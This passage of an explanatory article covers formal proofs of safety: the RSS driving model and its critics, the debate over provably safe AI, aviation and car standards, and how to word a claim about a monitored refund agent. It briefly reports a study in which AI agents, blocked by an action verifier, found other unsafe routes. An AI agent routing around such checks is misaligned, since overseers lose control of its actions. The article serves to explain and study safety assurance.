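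d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. With the figures from the highway example, the formula gives 123.75 m, which is exactly the gap that Prebet and colleagues' envelope requires before the car may accelerate.

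The theorem then follows by induction, as for the highway car. A car that reacts in time, stays within its stated limits and makes the proper response in every dangerous situation is never *responsible* for an accident, though it may still be in one. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from swerving into it.

The definition of responsibility is part of the specification, and people may disagree with it. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car and is hit, the driverless car is to blame under RSS only if it travelled at least as far as the pedestrian after the pedestrian became visible. With brakes of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, a car passing 2 m from the hidden spot is sure to be blameless at a constant speed of up to 2.6 m/s, or about 9 km/h. It could still hit a child who runs faster than that. Shalev-Shwartz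 and colleagues think it is common sense that the pedestrian would be to blame, but the child's parents might disagree.

The claim about sensing is statistical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that their way of combining sensors reaches one death in a billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. A rough calculation shows how this could work. If a sensing system runs for 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below 3 in 100,000 per hour. If two such systems fail independently, both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours.

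The reduction in testing depends on the two systems failing independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli reject. They argue that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, because it would need as much testing as the assumption is meant to avoid. Even if only 1% of each system's errors came from a shared cause such as fog, both systems would fail together up to 3 times in 10 million hours, which is 300 times the target.

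Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the proved half in a joint project with Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time. They found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 5 m/s², and the rear car reacts after one second and brakes at 10 m/s². Both need 40 m to stop, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the front car starts to slow first, so the gap shrinks by 2.5 m during the reaction time and by another 2.5 m before the rear car has slowed to the same speed. The cars collide if they start less than 5 m apart. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

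Their larger objection is to the numbers in the formula, because tyres, brakes, slopes, bends and ice all change how fast a car can stop. For two cars at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, their table of safe gaps runs from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor ones, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. Always keeping the worst-case distance would make a car useless on a dry summer day, but a car that assumed ordinary conditions would have no guarantee on ice. Some events, such as a boulder falling onto the road and stopping the front car at once, would violate any reasonable assumption.

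Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "icy hill", and proving a safe distance for each. The only probability left to estimate is that of the car picking the wrong region. But the car must then recognise ice before reaching it, so road condition becomes one more value that a parser can get wrong. The car can also choose a cautious region from indirect evidence, for example by slowing before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

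Mobileye describes RSS on its website as an "open, comprehensive, and verifiable mathematical model" for the safety of autonomous vehicles. That fairly describes the driving rule, except perhaps for "comprehensive", but it does not describe a car that applies the rule to its own estimates of distance and speed.

### The dispute over proofs for AI in general

Some researchers hope proofs will guarantee much more than compliance with a driving rule. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, set out a general scheme in which a world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier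 produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Critics replied in 2024 that a proof concerns symbols, and that no engineered object comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified properties of its landing software. Their result covered faults in the code but not the landing itself. The critics estimated that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. By the calculation used for the refund agent, removing that fifth would cut failures by a factor of 1.25.

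Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA. Critics said that proving such a machine never produces a harmful sequence would require a model of how any sequence affects a human body, which nobody is close to having. Defenders answered that the proposals did not claim to prove this. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a given place or until a given date.

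The defenders have a point, since a list of forbidden sequences is an exact specification and a DNA sequence is already structured text. Current tools could prove that the machine's program rejects everything on the list. But this property is narrower than "safe", because a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. The critics' objection does hold for the proposals' broader goals, such as keeping the risk of harmful uses below a stated bound.

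A proved bound on risk also depends on the world model being right. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most 1 in a million if the model is correct. If assessors think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that could invalidate the bound, they can claim only that the probability of harm is at most about 1%.

The critics also asked how a buyer could know that the machine they receive is the one the proof covers. For ordinary software, a buyer can partly check this with a cryptographic hash of the file. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot do this because they never see the file.

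Advocates expected AI to make the whole scheme practical. Critics agreed AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help as much with models and specifications. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits the critics' view. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library and its proofs, but pipelines that also wrote their own specifications often produced ones that required little or nothing of the code. As proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the world model make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

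Specialists who met in Japan in March 2026 said it was still difficult to give strong guarantees for physical systems with learned parts. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026) blame a lack of suitable formal models and scalable methods in their report on the meeting, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In one of the main talks, Lei Ma argued that large AI models need statistical bounds because verification that yields only a proof or a counterexample does not suit them.

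For software agents, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. They also describe a drawback of checking single actions, which they call the verifier tax. Their evidence for it is a single study of agents that carry out transactions. A check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so later work may change the figures a great deal.

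### What standards ask for

Aviation rules require any failure that could destroy an aircraft to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of the whole fleet. Littlewood and Rushby explain how this requirement becomes a probability limit of one in a billion per hour. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten possible catastrophic failures, the requirement allows each of these 100 failures about once in a billion hours.

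The number does not apply to software in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults. DO-178C, the current guidance for aircraft software, instead sets stricter standards for development and checking as the consequences of a failure become more serious. It gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs, but they have to state and justify the assumptions behind each proof.

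Aviation guidance also gives credit for a simple monitor. Under the edition of ARP4754 that Littlewood and Rushby describe, a system can meet the highest assurance level, A, with a main channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A.

The general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its highest safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

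ISO 21448, the car standard on the Safety of the Intended Functionality, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. Koopman and colleagues explain that it sorts situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers have to shrink the known unsafe group and make a reasonable effort to find unknown hazards. A proof can move situations into the known safe group, as far as its assumptions hold, but it cannot find situations missing from the model.

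### Wording a claim

"Formally verified refund agent" gives a shop no way to estimate its losses. A useful statement names the property, the assumptions, the verification boundary and the measured error of the parser. With invented figures, it could read as follows:

Lean has checked a proof that version 3 of the refund monitor never approves more than $500 in total for one order, and never approves a damage refund unless the order is recorded as "arrived broken". The proof assumes that the shop's database is correct and that every refund passes through the monitor. It covers the monitor's source code, but not the compiler or the language model that reads customers' messages and photos. Between March and May 2026, staff identified 3,000 damage claims for goods that had arrived intact. The model recorded "arrived broken" in 30 of them (1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.4%).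 Nobody has measured this error rate for customers who try to mislead the model.

The version number matters because a change to the rule requires a new proof, and a change to the language model requires a new measurement. The period and source of the claims show which customers the 1% applies to. A seller would most like to leave out the last sentence, but a shop that expects fraud needs it more than the rest.

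Claims about physical systems need the same care. The claim that the taxiing aircraft of Lin and colleagues is "provably safe" would be better if it also gave the length of the run, the limits on reading errors, and the share of test images whose errors stayed within those limits.

A precise statement also shows how the proof limits losses when the parser fails. If the shop receives 10,000 damage claims a year for goods that arrived intact, and they resemble the ones that staff checked, it should expect about 100 wrong refunds. The proof does not prevent these errors, but it guarantees that no refund exceeds $500, whatever the customer wrote and however the language model interpreted it. The expected loss is therefore at most about $50,000 a year.
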